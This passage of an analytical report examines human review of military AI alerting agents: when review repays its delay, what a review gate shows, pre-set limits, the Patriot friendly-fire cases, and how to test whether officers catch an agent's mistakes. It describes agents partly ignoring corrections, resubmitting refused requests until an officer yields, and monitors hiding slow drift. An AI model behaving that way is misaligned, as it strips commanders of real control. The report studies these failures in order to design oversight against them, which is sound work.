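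| Proposed action | C | L | r | Harm that review prevents | Harm from delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a camera | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 2.35 | Act at once |
| Divert a drone on a spare patrol | 3 | 10 | 0.8 | 1.27 | 4.7 | Act at once |
| Divert a drone covering moving troops | 50 | 10 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 4.7 | Review first |
| Visibly raise the alert state | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 42.4 | 9.4 | Review first |
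| Visibly raise the alert state, with an over-trusting reviewer | 100 | 20 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.4 | Review does not repay its delay |

The two drone cases involve the same order to the same kind of aircraft and differ only in what the drone was protecting before it moved. A rule that allowed or forbade all drone retasking would get one of them wrong. An agent can distinguish them only if someone has told it what each drone is protecting.

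Reviewing changes to the alert state is no longer worthwhile if the reviewer over-trusts the agent and catches only 10% of wrong actions, because the delay then causes more harm than the review prevents. In this example, the reviewer has to catch about 18% of wrong actions to justify the wait.

If a review fails this test, that alone isn't enough reason to let the agent raise the alert state by itself. The test compares acting at once with only that review, and a better one might be available. It also leaves out accountability, since a force may want a person to answer for a visible move even when the check adds little. The force should fix the review or choose a less visible action, for which a mistake would do less harm.

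How long an officer should be allowed to take depends on the quality of the reviewer and the chance that the threat is real. Suppose the review of the alert state lasts two minutes and the loss from delay grows by 10 units a minute. It would be worth waiting up to about nine minutes for the good reviewer, but only about 68 seconds for the over-trusting one. Waiting becomes less worthwhile as a real threat becomes more likely, and with the good reviewer and a two-minute review, the force should act before the review once that chance passes 80%.

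When only one sensor has detected something and the chance of a threat is 4.5%, whether a camera should wait for review depends on the value of the officer's attention. The rule leaves that out and favors waiting, because review would prevent 0.76 units of harm and cause 0.23. This result is odd, since turning the camera is how the force would find out whether the alert was real. If the attention each review takes is worth more than about half a needless camera turn, the camera should move by itself, as it probably should on a busy watch.

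A more serious omission is that reviewers sometimes reject real threats. Let m be the share of real threats that the reviewer rejects and M the loss from failing to respond at all. Review is then worthwhile when

(1 − p) × r × C > p × [(1 − m) × L + m × M]

Suppose M is 1,000, ten times the loss from a needless change in posture. If the reviewer rejects 5% of real threats, the expected loss on the right is about 32 units, and the review is still worthwhile because it prevents a loss of 42. The two losses are equal at a rejection rate of around 7%. At 10% the expected loss rises to about 55, and the review does more harm than good. An officer can catch more false alarms just by refusing more requests, so a force that praised reviewers only for the false alarms they stopped might make itself less safe.

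The review gate should give officers more options than approval and refusal. An officer who doubts an alert could delay the posture change while checking the alert with another sensor, and a refused alert should stay on the list in case new evidence arrives.

Engineers who build civilian agents often use a simpler rule. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent must ask a person when its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, when the action is irreversible or when the cost exceeds a budget. The rule is easy to program and suits the guide's examples of irreversible actions, such as sending emails, deleting files and making purchases. But it doesn't account for what happens while the agent waits for an answer. It would delay an irreversible response to a missile seconds from impact, and it could delay redirecting a camera because the agent was only 47% confident.

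### What a reviewer needs

The value of r depends heavily on what the gate shows the officer and lets the officer do. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that preserving human authority takes more than having a person somewhere in the chain, and it sets four requirements. Staff must be able to reject an output without disrupting their work, and to see which model, data and rules produced it. Difficult or high-consequence cases must go automatically to a higher level, and no output may directly trigger a coercive or strategically important action.

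These requirements are sensible, but a gate that meets all of them could still give the reviewer a convincing mistake and no way to detect it. The false alarms at NORAD and on the Vincennes suggest also requiring independent evidence and a record of what the agent left out. The specification below is original analysis that combines these additions with published proposals.

The officer should have evidence from at least one independent source before a visible change in posture. An independent source is a sensor or organisation that the original detection did not influence, so a second summary of the same radar track doesn't count. If no independent source can report in time, the gate should display this, and the agent should not raise its estimate as if one had reported.

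If a force short of officers uses a second AI as the reviewer, that AI should work from the sensor data, without seeing the first agent's written reasoning. In research by Khalifa and colleagues, cited by Richard and colleagues, altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged increased the false-positive rate of AI judges by up to 90%. Even without seeing the reasoning, an AI reviewer may miss the same things as the first agent.

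The officer also needs to see where each claim came from and what has happened to it since. The Brazilian proposal requires a justification that the decision-maker can trace to the data sources the agent consulted. The trace should give the time of each observation and mark every point where a model interpreted it. Commanders in the Chinese ship case would then have known that a single chatbot had interpreted all the evidence about the cargo.

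Provenance records also help a commander correct mistakes. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a scenario in which eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an adversary feeds them false sensor data. Three accept the data and report a valuable target. The commander tells all eight to disregard the target, but one drone acknowledges the order and then shifts only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. Because the system has recorded which conclusions came from the false data, the commander can reset those and keep the rest. The scenario is invented, so it illustrates the purpose of such records but doesn't show that the method works.

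The agent should state its uncertainty about what an object is separately from its uncertainty about what the object intends to do. It may assign a 95% probability to a contact being a small fast boat but have almost no basis for estimating whether the boat will attack. If the display shows only "95%" beside "possible attack craft", the officer could take it to mean that an attack is 95% likely. Scale AI criticises existing sensor-fusion software for failing to give commanders quantitative measures of risk. Such measures would help if someone has checked the agent's past estimates against what happened.

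The screen should also show what the agent suppressed. The officer should see whether other sensors searched and detected nothing, which feeds the agent reduced to summaries, and whether it closed similar alerts earlier in the watch. A complete list would distract from the decision, so the screen might show a count of suppressed items and the few most likely to change the officer's decision, with the rest a click away.

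The review gate must specify who decides, normally the officer who already has that authority under doctrine. If a request goes to a whole operations room, each officer may assume that another has checked it. The gate also needs a second named officer to receive the request if the first does not answer, and a stated default if neither does.

Finally, the named officer needs real power to refuse. Refusing should take no more effort than approving, and the agent should have no other way to carry out the action. Richard and colleagues describe software that checks an agent's proposed action against written rules just before the agent's output becomes a command to a tool. Such software can enforce a rule that no warning condition changes without the air defence commander's approval. It can't enforce an instruction to "support the commander's intent", because that is too vague to check.

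An agent might also accept a correction and then largely ignore it, as the drone that gave up only part of its watch shows. Similarly, an agent that is refused one drone could ask for another, or resubmit the request with new reasons until a tired officer agrees. A refusal should therefore cover the purpose of the request for a set period, unless the agent can point to a new observation.

All of this can fit on one screen. Suppose an agent wants to move a drone from the southern channel to a boat four miles north for 12 minutes. The gate shows that one radar has detected the boat, no other sensor has observed it, and the chance of an attack is about 4.5%. It warns that the move would leave the southern channel without video and that the unit there has not replied. It names the collection manager as the person who decides, and the drone stays where it is if nobody answers within two minutes.

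### Limits set in advance for fast threats

When a missile is seconds away, nobody has time to review the response, but a commander can review in advance the rule under which the force will respond. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that operators have to activate the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot. The main human decision is therefore whether the danger of a slow response at that place and time justifies the danger of a wrong one.

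Patriot's history shows how such an arrangement can fail. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley considers automatic mode necessary against ballistic missiles because those engagements are too fast and complex for direct human control.

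The engineers adapted the logic of that mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded skies where it is far easier to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Under the review rule, p was lower for Patriot, and a wrong action could kill a friendly crew. The mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun. Commanders should likewise be wary of applying an alerting agent's limits for an empty stretch of ocean to a busy strait.

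In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members, as New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* recounts. According to Hawley, commanders then wanted a second check before any further launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready status.

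Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the crews to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

The standby rule was a review gate, and a person made the decision, but he either did not know or did not remember what the software would do next. His order to change readiness, which is a posture change under every definition in doctrine, had the effect of an order to shoot. A review gate should therefore show the officer what will happen after approval, including how other automated systems will respond.

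The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for each engagement. Hawley argues that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can. The delay harmed no one because no more missiles came.

A workable limit lies between these two arrangements. It should specify the trigger, the permitted actions, the area, the number of assets and when permission ends. An article from the Marine Corps Association (2025) proposes something similar, called "springing authority", for small units cut off from headquarters. Headquarters would forecast likely situations and approve responses in advance, and the authority would take effect only under set conditions.

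That proposal concerns human leaders. For an agent, the trigger should also be outside its control, such as detections by two independent sensors or a commander's declaration. If an agent gains authority when an attack has begun, and the agent itself judges whether one has, it can gain that authority by mistake.

Permission should also expire. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, annotated by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), requires a weapon to complete an engagement within limits of time and place. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. An agent's permission to move cameras could expire at the end of the watch, and its permission to switch on a radar could expire after ten minutes, unless a named officer renewed it. Without an expiry time, a permission granted for one tense night could remain in force long after it was needed,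 as forgotten exclusions do in computer security.

What should happen when the time limit expires depends on the action. A diverted drone or camera can return to its previous task. But a radar that switched itself off during an attack would be dangerous, and an opponent who knew about the timer could wait for it to run out. For posture changes, the agent should warn the responsible officer well before the limit. If nobody answers, the force should briefly hold its current posture while the request goes to the next officer in the chain.

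Sahoo proposes a stricter fallback for lost contact, under which an agent that misses a scheduled check-in may take only reversible actions until a person restores the link. This is safer than exceeding a limit when nobody answers, as the ambulance imagined by Hepworth and colleagues did. But the agent could still switch on a radar, because it could switch the radar off again. The fallback should allow only actions that are both reversible and hard for an adversary to see, except for responses to an attack that a commander has separately authorised the agent to make.

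An agent could also take several small actions, each within its limits, that together look like mobilisation, such as moving three drones, switching on a radar and alerting a missile crew. Sahoo proposes giving every action an irreversibility score between 0 and 1 and having the agent pause when its total reaches a budget set by the commander. In the river scenario, the eight drones have a budget of 5 each and 25 together. If they all used the same amount, the group would reach its limit when each drone had used just over 3, still well below its own limit.

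The idea needs two changes for an alerting agent. The budget should count visibility as well as irreversibility, or the radar would use almost none of it. The budget also needs a rule for refilling. In Sahoo's scenario, the drones have 71% of their budget left at one point, and 12 minutes later their overall control score, which can never exceed the share of budget left, has risen to 86%. The total used can't fall by itself, so somebody must have topped up the budget, but the scenario does not say who. Refilling the budget renews the agent's permission to act, so only the commander who set it should have the power to refill it.

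### Whether review is too slow

Scale AI argues in a white paper that keeping humans in the loop ends up "bottlenecking and stalling action". This is true for missiles in flight but less persuasive for most changes in posture. In the example above, a good review of a visible alert is worth a wait of several minutes, and an officer can compare two displays in much less time.

A force can also keep the reviewer and reduce the loss from waiting. While the officer reads, the agent can turn cameras, work out the drone's route and draft the orders, so approval takes effect immediately. Crews can begin preparations that nobody outside the base can see. The bomber crews who started their engines in 1980 took a similar but more visible step.

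Posture requests should also go ahead of ordinary alerts in the queue. If they had to wait behind an officer's 30-minute backlog, any review would seem slow, even if the check itself took one minute.

Calculating the right delay requires at least a rough idea of how much harm each minute of delay does. A later Scale AI paper suggests exercises in which commanders try different levels of risk to find a balance between trusting agents and using their own judgement. Those exercises could supply estimates of L for particular threats. If an estimate showed that even a short review would do too much harm, the commander could set limits in advance and accept in writing the mistakes that would follow.

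### Whether review is only a formality

Hawley's experience supports the opposite complaint, that requiring a person's approval may change nothing. When he wrote, US rules had required "positive human control" of systems such as Patriot for roughly 20 years, but nobody had clearly defined the term. Developers and users said they met the requirement even when this meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

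The work makes attention hard to sustain. After the 2003 shootings, Major General Michael Vane asked how a crew could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that people can do this reliably, and considers it in many respects unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system dependably.

The Army improved the review by adding oversight of decisions to engage, and it began teaching crews to question how the system had classified a track. But it did not substantially lengthen training, and crews still moved on before becoming truly proficient. When Hawley wrote in 2017, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. The changes may have raised r, but clearly not enough to make a gate dependable in an unfamiliar situation.

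This is a good argument against relying on one gate for everything, but a weaker one against gates in general, because a watch officer checking a proposed posture change has an easier task than a Patriot crew. The agent presents a specific request, often with minutes to decide, and the officer does not have to notice the problem unprompted. An officer who sees two requests in a night can give each more attention than one who approves 200 camera movements, which is another reason not to require approval for camera movements.

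A review that is only a formality can place blame on someone who had little control. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the Patriot missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. If a force cannot give an officer the evidence, time and training to refuse an agent's request, it should record the commander who set the agent's limits as the decision-maker.

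## How to test whether human review works

A force that relies on officers to stop an agent's mistakes needs evidence that they do. Engineers organise such evidence into an assurance case, which consists of a claim about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence of what testers observed, and an argument for why the same should hold in real use.

For an air-defence headquarters, the claim might be that watch officers stop at least 80% of an agent's wrong requests to raise the alert state. The evidence might be that officers in a simulator stopped 85%. The argument is then the reason to expect officers to do as well at four in the morning with a backlog as they did in the simulator, where they were expecting a test and had one request on the screen at ten in the morning. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weak part of the case for agents. A supplier can state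 clear claims and run many tests without giving a good reason to expect the system to behave in service as it did in testing.

### The perimeter-security trial

In the Pentagon's 2020 trial of computer vision on base cameras, the software did well by day and at night but poorly at dawn and dusk. The Joint AI Center therefore had good reason to advise bases to halve the guard only during the hours when the software did well. It put this advice in a model card, a set of instructions for using the software safely.

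The argument works because tomorrow's daylight will be much like the daylight in the test, and any guard can tell when dusk is coming. The instructions also contained no claim about the hours when the software did badly, whereas an average would have hidden its poor performance then. If software catches 98% of intruders for 22 hours a day and 60% during the two hours around dusk, its average is about 95%, but an intruder who knows this will come at dusk, when the software misses 40%.

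The story comes from Scale AI's white paper, which cites no source for it and gives no detection rates. No first-hand report of the trial appears to be public. In the JAIC's own account, its test team used representative data to compare suppliers' models and recommend which to field. This fits the story but does not confirm it. Scale AI has since trained perimeter-security models for the Air Force, so it has a commercial interest in the example.

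The trial, as Scale AI describes it, also compared software with people and did not test guards working with the software. Advice to halve the guard depends on the assumption that the remaining guards would still respond in time and notice some of what the software missed, which needed a separate test.

A later test at Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky used a different product, Scylla. Putnam (2024) reported in *Huntsville Center begins phase 2 of testing AI security systems at BGAD* that the second phase covered dense vegetation and a perimeter with traffic behind it, both sensible places to look for failures. According to Joint Base San Antonio, the project lead later said the software detected more than 96% of threats and gave far fewer false alarms. A commander deciding where to remove guards would need the detection rate broken down by vegetation, traffic and open ground.

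### What existing tests assume

An alerting agent is harder to test than a camera model because it chooses its own sensors, works in several steps and may remember earlier watches. Richard and colleagues took their 240 testing practices mainly from US, British and NATO documents, covering everything from tests of single components to monitoring in service. They then worked out what each practice takes for granted, and arrived at eight assumptions:

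| What the tests assume | How an alerting agent could break the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behaviour into a manageable set of cases | Two requests to move a drone look alike, but one uncovers moving troops |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent decides which sensors to query |
| The system's connections stay fixed | Someone adds an allied feed after the tests |
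| Behaviour is repeatable | An early choice of sensor changes every later step |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory grows during service |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | One agent's mistake becomes another agent's evidence |
| A person can supervise the system | Requests arrive faster than an officer can check them |

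Tests should be repeated because one success is weak evidence about an agent whose behaviour varies. An agent that flags a particular attack 80% of the time has about an even chance of flagging it in three tests in a row. Richard and colleagues recommend running the same scenario many times with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory, and recording the steps as well as the result. The steps matter because two runs might both end in a correct alert, even if the agent took a drone away from a convoy to get it in one of them.

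Testers also need many runs to tell whether an update helped. Richard and colleagues cite research on ten recent designs for coordinating several agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

An agent with memory can change after testing, so its test results go out of date. Testers can keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed, and regularly give both versions the same sample of live data. If the two rank the same boat differently, the cause is probably something the agent learned in service, and testers can alter individual memories to find out which one. The comparison does not show which version is right, since the agent in service may have learned something true about local ferries.

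The frozen copy also serves as a fixed baseline. Monitoring software often compares an agent's recent behaviour with a baseline that keeps updating, and Richard and colleagues warn that such a baseline can adjust to a slow decline and hide it. If an agent's alerts about small boats fell by 2% a week, no single week would look alarming, but after a year the agent would be sending about 65% fewer.

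Objectives are the hardest of the three to test, because testers have no accepted criterion for telling a sensible change of priorities from a misreading of the commander's intent. They can at least change the commander's priorities halfway through an exercise and measure how long the agent takes to adjust. Richard and colleagues report that agents with high overall success can still recover poorly when their goals change.

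The analysis is conceptual, based on descriptions of agents and of test methods rather than on tests of an agent. It also relies on public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems it identifies. The eight assumptions are a good checklist for a buyer but do not show that any particular system fails.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that it is hard to generalise from particular tests of AI systems because their outputs are unpredictable, they are sensitive to small changes in input, and they are updated frequently.

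Richard and colleagues identify human supervision as the largest gap, but they do not assess methods for testing it. Those methods come from research on people, which their collection of practices leaves out. They think testers must first measure the agent's stability as a baseline for judging officers' trust. The Pentagon guidebook calls it critical to test calibrated trust and human-machine teaming. Scale AI says it evaluates the oversight system as well as the models and agents, but its white paper gives no results.

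### Testing the officer and the agent together

Testing the agent and the officers separately can make the two together look much safer than they are. Suppose an agent misses 5% of threats and officers working alone miss 20%. Multiplying these rates gives a combined miss rate of 1%. But officers with an agent look at the raw feeds less, and a boat that the agent misses may also be hard for a person to spot. If officers find only one in ten of the threats the agent missed, the combined miss rate is 4.5%.

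The six measures below are original analysis, and the numbers are illustrative. The first uses an old engineering technique, planting known faults and watching how far they spread, which Richard and colleagues recommend for groups of agents.

#### Planted false alerts

Testers can send an officer alerts they know to be wrong, such as "possible attack craft" for a boat whose video shows a crew hauling nets. The share the officer rejects estimates r, the share of wrong actions that review catches. If an officer rejects 16 of 20, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%. This is enough to show that the officer beats the 18% needed to justify a two-minute review in the alert-state example, but not to support a claim of "at least 80%". Even rejecting 80 of 100 would not support that claim, because the interval would still start at about 71%.

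An officer could score perfectly by rejecting everything, so testers must plant realistic attacks as well. In the same example, review did more harm than good once officers rejected more than about 7% of real threats. To be 95% confident that an officer is below that rate, testers would need to see the officer approve 42 planted attacks in a row.

Planted alerts work best for questions with a known answer, such as whether a boat is carrying nets. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, points out that the usual grounds for trusting a system help least with predictions and assessments of enemy intent, which people may still dispute after the event. When a request depends on intent, testers could score whether the officer looked for the relevant evidence instead of whether the officer's guess matched their own.

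Officers who know that tests are common may check more carefully, which improves safety but makes review look more effective than it would be without the tests. Planting alerts in a live system is also dangerous, as NORAD found in 1979 when a test scenario reached its warning screens. The software should give each planted alert a mark, hidden from the officer, that prevents any order based on it from leaving the room. Tests that involve raising the alert state should be run in a simulator.

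#### Threats the agent fails to flag

Testers can have a friendly boat play the attacker and watch whether the officer notices it without an alert. They should reuse contacts that the agent missed in earlier trials, because these are more likely to look harmless to people too. If testers instead delete the alert for an obvious attack craft, officers may find it easily.

This test measures how well officers make up for the agent's omissions but not how often the agent makes them. An officer who fails may have taken the lack of alerts to mean nothing was wrong, had no time to look elsewhere, or had no access to the raw feed, so testers should record which feeds were open.

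#### Rejection rates and reasons

A high approval rate fits both good alerts and careless review:

| In 100 requests | Accurate agent, careful officer | Poor agent, careless officer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong requests | 3 | 20 |
| Wrong requests the officer rejects | 3 | 3 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong requests the officer approves | 0 | 17 |

Planted alerts can separate the two cases. Let A be the approval rate, w the share of requests that are wrong, and m the share of sound requests that the officer rejects. The officer approves most of the sound requests and some of the wrong ones, so

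A = (1 − w) × (1 − m) + w × (1 − r)

which rearranges to

w = (1 − m − A) ÷ (r − m)

Suppose the officer never rejects a sound request. If planted alerts show that the officer catches every wrong request, a 97% approval rate means that 3% of the agent's requests are wrong. If the officer catches only 15% of them, the same approval rate means that 20% are wrong. The force can therefore estimate the agent's error rate in service without finding out the truth about every boat. When the catch rate is low, a small error in measuring it changes the estimate substantially. A catch rate of 10% instead of 15% would raise the estimated error rate from 20% to 30%. The method also depends on planted mistakes being as hard to spot as real ones.

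Reviewers' reasons for rejecting an alert help show whether the agent made a mistake. "Video shows fishing nets" counts against the agent, while "drone needed by the convoy" may not. But reviewers can invent a reason after deciding. Asking for reasons only on rejections would also make rejecting harder than approving, so a headquarters could ask for them on a random sample of both.

#### Time spent on each alert

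Short review times can prove that a check did not happen. If opening the second sensor's video takes 40 seconds, an officer who approved a request in 15 seconds did not watch it. A long review does not prove that the officer watched the video, because they may have been studying the radar track or answering the phone.

How review time varies across alerts is more useful than the average. An officer who spends 10 seconds on easy alerts and 3 minutes on hard ones is probably reading them, while one who spends 20 seconds on every alert may not be. Managers should not turn review time into a target, since officers could meet a minimum by leaving the window open.

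#### Performance with the agent switched off

A headquarters can test whether officers could take over from the agent by running a watch without it. Repeating the test every few months shows whether they are losing that ability. Testers can count missed threats and measure how fast the backlog grows. Officers who do well may still be poor reviewers, because searching for threats and questioning a recommendation are different skills.

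A second version of the test checks whether officers notice a failure, which an announced outage does not. The agent keeps running but stops receiving one feed without warning, and testers time how long the officer takes to notice.

#### Comparison with people working alone

The National Academies wrote in a study of testing for the US Air Force that users will judge an AI system against how well the job was done before the system arrived. A headquarters should measure that baseline before it installs the agent, while its officers are still practiced at working without it. Scale AI recommends comparing planning staffs that use agents with staffs that do not.

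A third group, in which the agent acts without review, shows whether the officer adds anything. Different crews should start with different arrangements, so that practice does not inflate the results of whichever comes last. Testers could also vary the officers' training. In *Hybrid Security Systems*, Ameen, Stone and colleagues (2024) studied security staff with different levels of training and AI assistance.

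One score can combine both kinds of mistake. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026), a US government test of software that looks for emergencies in images, uses a weighted detection cost. Suppose an exercise contains 20 threats and 80 harmless contacts, and a missed threat costs ten times as much as a needless response:

| Who decides | Missed threats | Needless responses | Total cost |
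|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 6 | 8 | 68 |
| Agent alone | 3 | 20 | 50 |
| Officer reviewing the agent | 4 | 5 | 45 |

Review scores best here, although the officer wrongly rejected one real threat. If a missed threat were weighted more than 15 times as heavily as a needless response, the agent alone would score better. The commander therefore has to set the weights before the exercise, or whoever reports the results can pick weights that favor the option they prefer. Threats are also far more common in this exercise than on a real watch, where false alarms would affect the score more and officers would be less alert.

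### When results expire

Testing one officer with 20 false alerts and 42 attacks would take more than 12 weeks if testers planted one request in each watch and the officer stood five watches a week. The agent may change in that time. A force would therefore have to do most of the testing in a simulator, and plant a few harmless requests on real watches to check that officers behave the same way there. If they do, the force can argue that the simulator results apply to real use.

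Richard and colleagues propose giving test evidence defined expiry conditions and a named owner. Results should expire on a set date, or sooner if the agent gets a new model or sensor, the force moves to a different sea, or the agent drifts too far from its frozen copy. They should also expire when many of the officers leave, because the results describe the officers and agent together, and the replacements have not been tested with the agent.

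Retesting everything after each small update would be impractical. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing from medical regulation, in which a manufacturer can get a limited range of changes approved in advance. A force might allow new map data without a retest but require one for a new method of ranking boats.

An out-of-date certificate can itself do harm. The West Point cadets changed their answers more readily when the survey described the adviser as well tested, so officers may trust an agent more because of a test it passed two versions ago. The screen should show when the test results expire and which conditions they cover.

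### Who may suspend an agent

The officer who can delegate a decision should also be able to withdraw the delegation. That officer is the collection manager for drones and the air defence commander for posture. But a watch officer may see the problem first, at night, and should be able to stop the agent from moving anything until the responsible commander has looked at the case. The alerts should keep running during the stop. Without them, the overloaded watch in the queue example falls behind by 10 alerts an hour, and an officer who expects that will hesitate to stop the agent.

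If suspension is easy, an officer annoyed by a few false alarms may suspend a good agent. The suspension should therefore either lapse or go to the commander, with a written reason, by the end of the watch. After a real fault, the agent should have to pass a new test before its authority is restored, and the supplier should not decide whether it has passed.

Some suspensions can follow a rule set in advance, such as the perimeter guidance that bases consider turning the software off at dusk. Poor review could also be a trigger. For example, a headquarters could stop counting an officer's approval as a safeguard if the officer catches 10 or fewer of 20 planted false alerts. An officer who catches 80% of false alerts on average would fail by chance about once in 400 such tests, while one who catches 40% would fail 87% of the time. Until someone retrains or replaces an officer who fails, the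 agent's requests for visible changes in posture should go to another reviewer.

It is less clear who would run all these tests. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, the Joint AI Center's first director, said after he retired that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updating. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the AI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf said the department had cut its operational test office in half. A War on the Rocks commentary welcomes an order to create standard testing methods but argues that the department can't independently verify what AI suppliers deliver.

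Civilian research will not fill much of the gap. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* reports that only about 2% of studies that benchmark language models concern defence, and most of those deal with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. A headquarters can still do some of the testing itself, because it can plant a false alert and count who catches it without access to the supplier's model.
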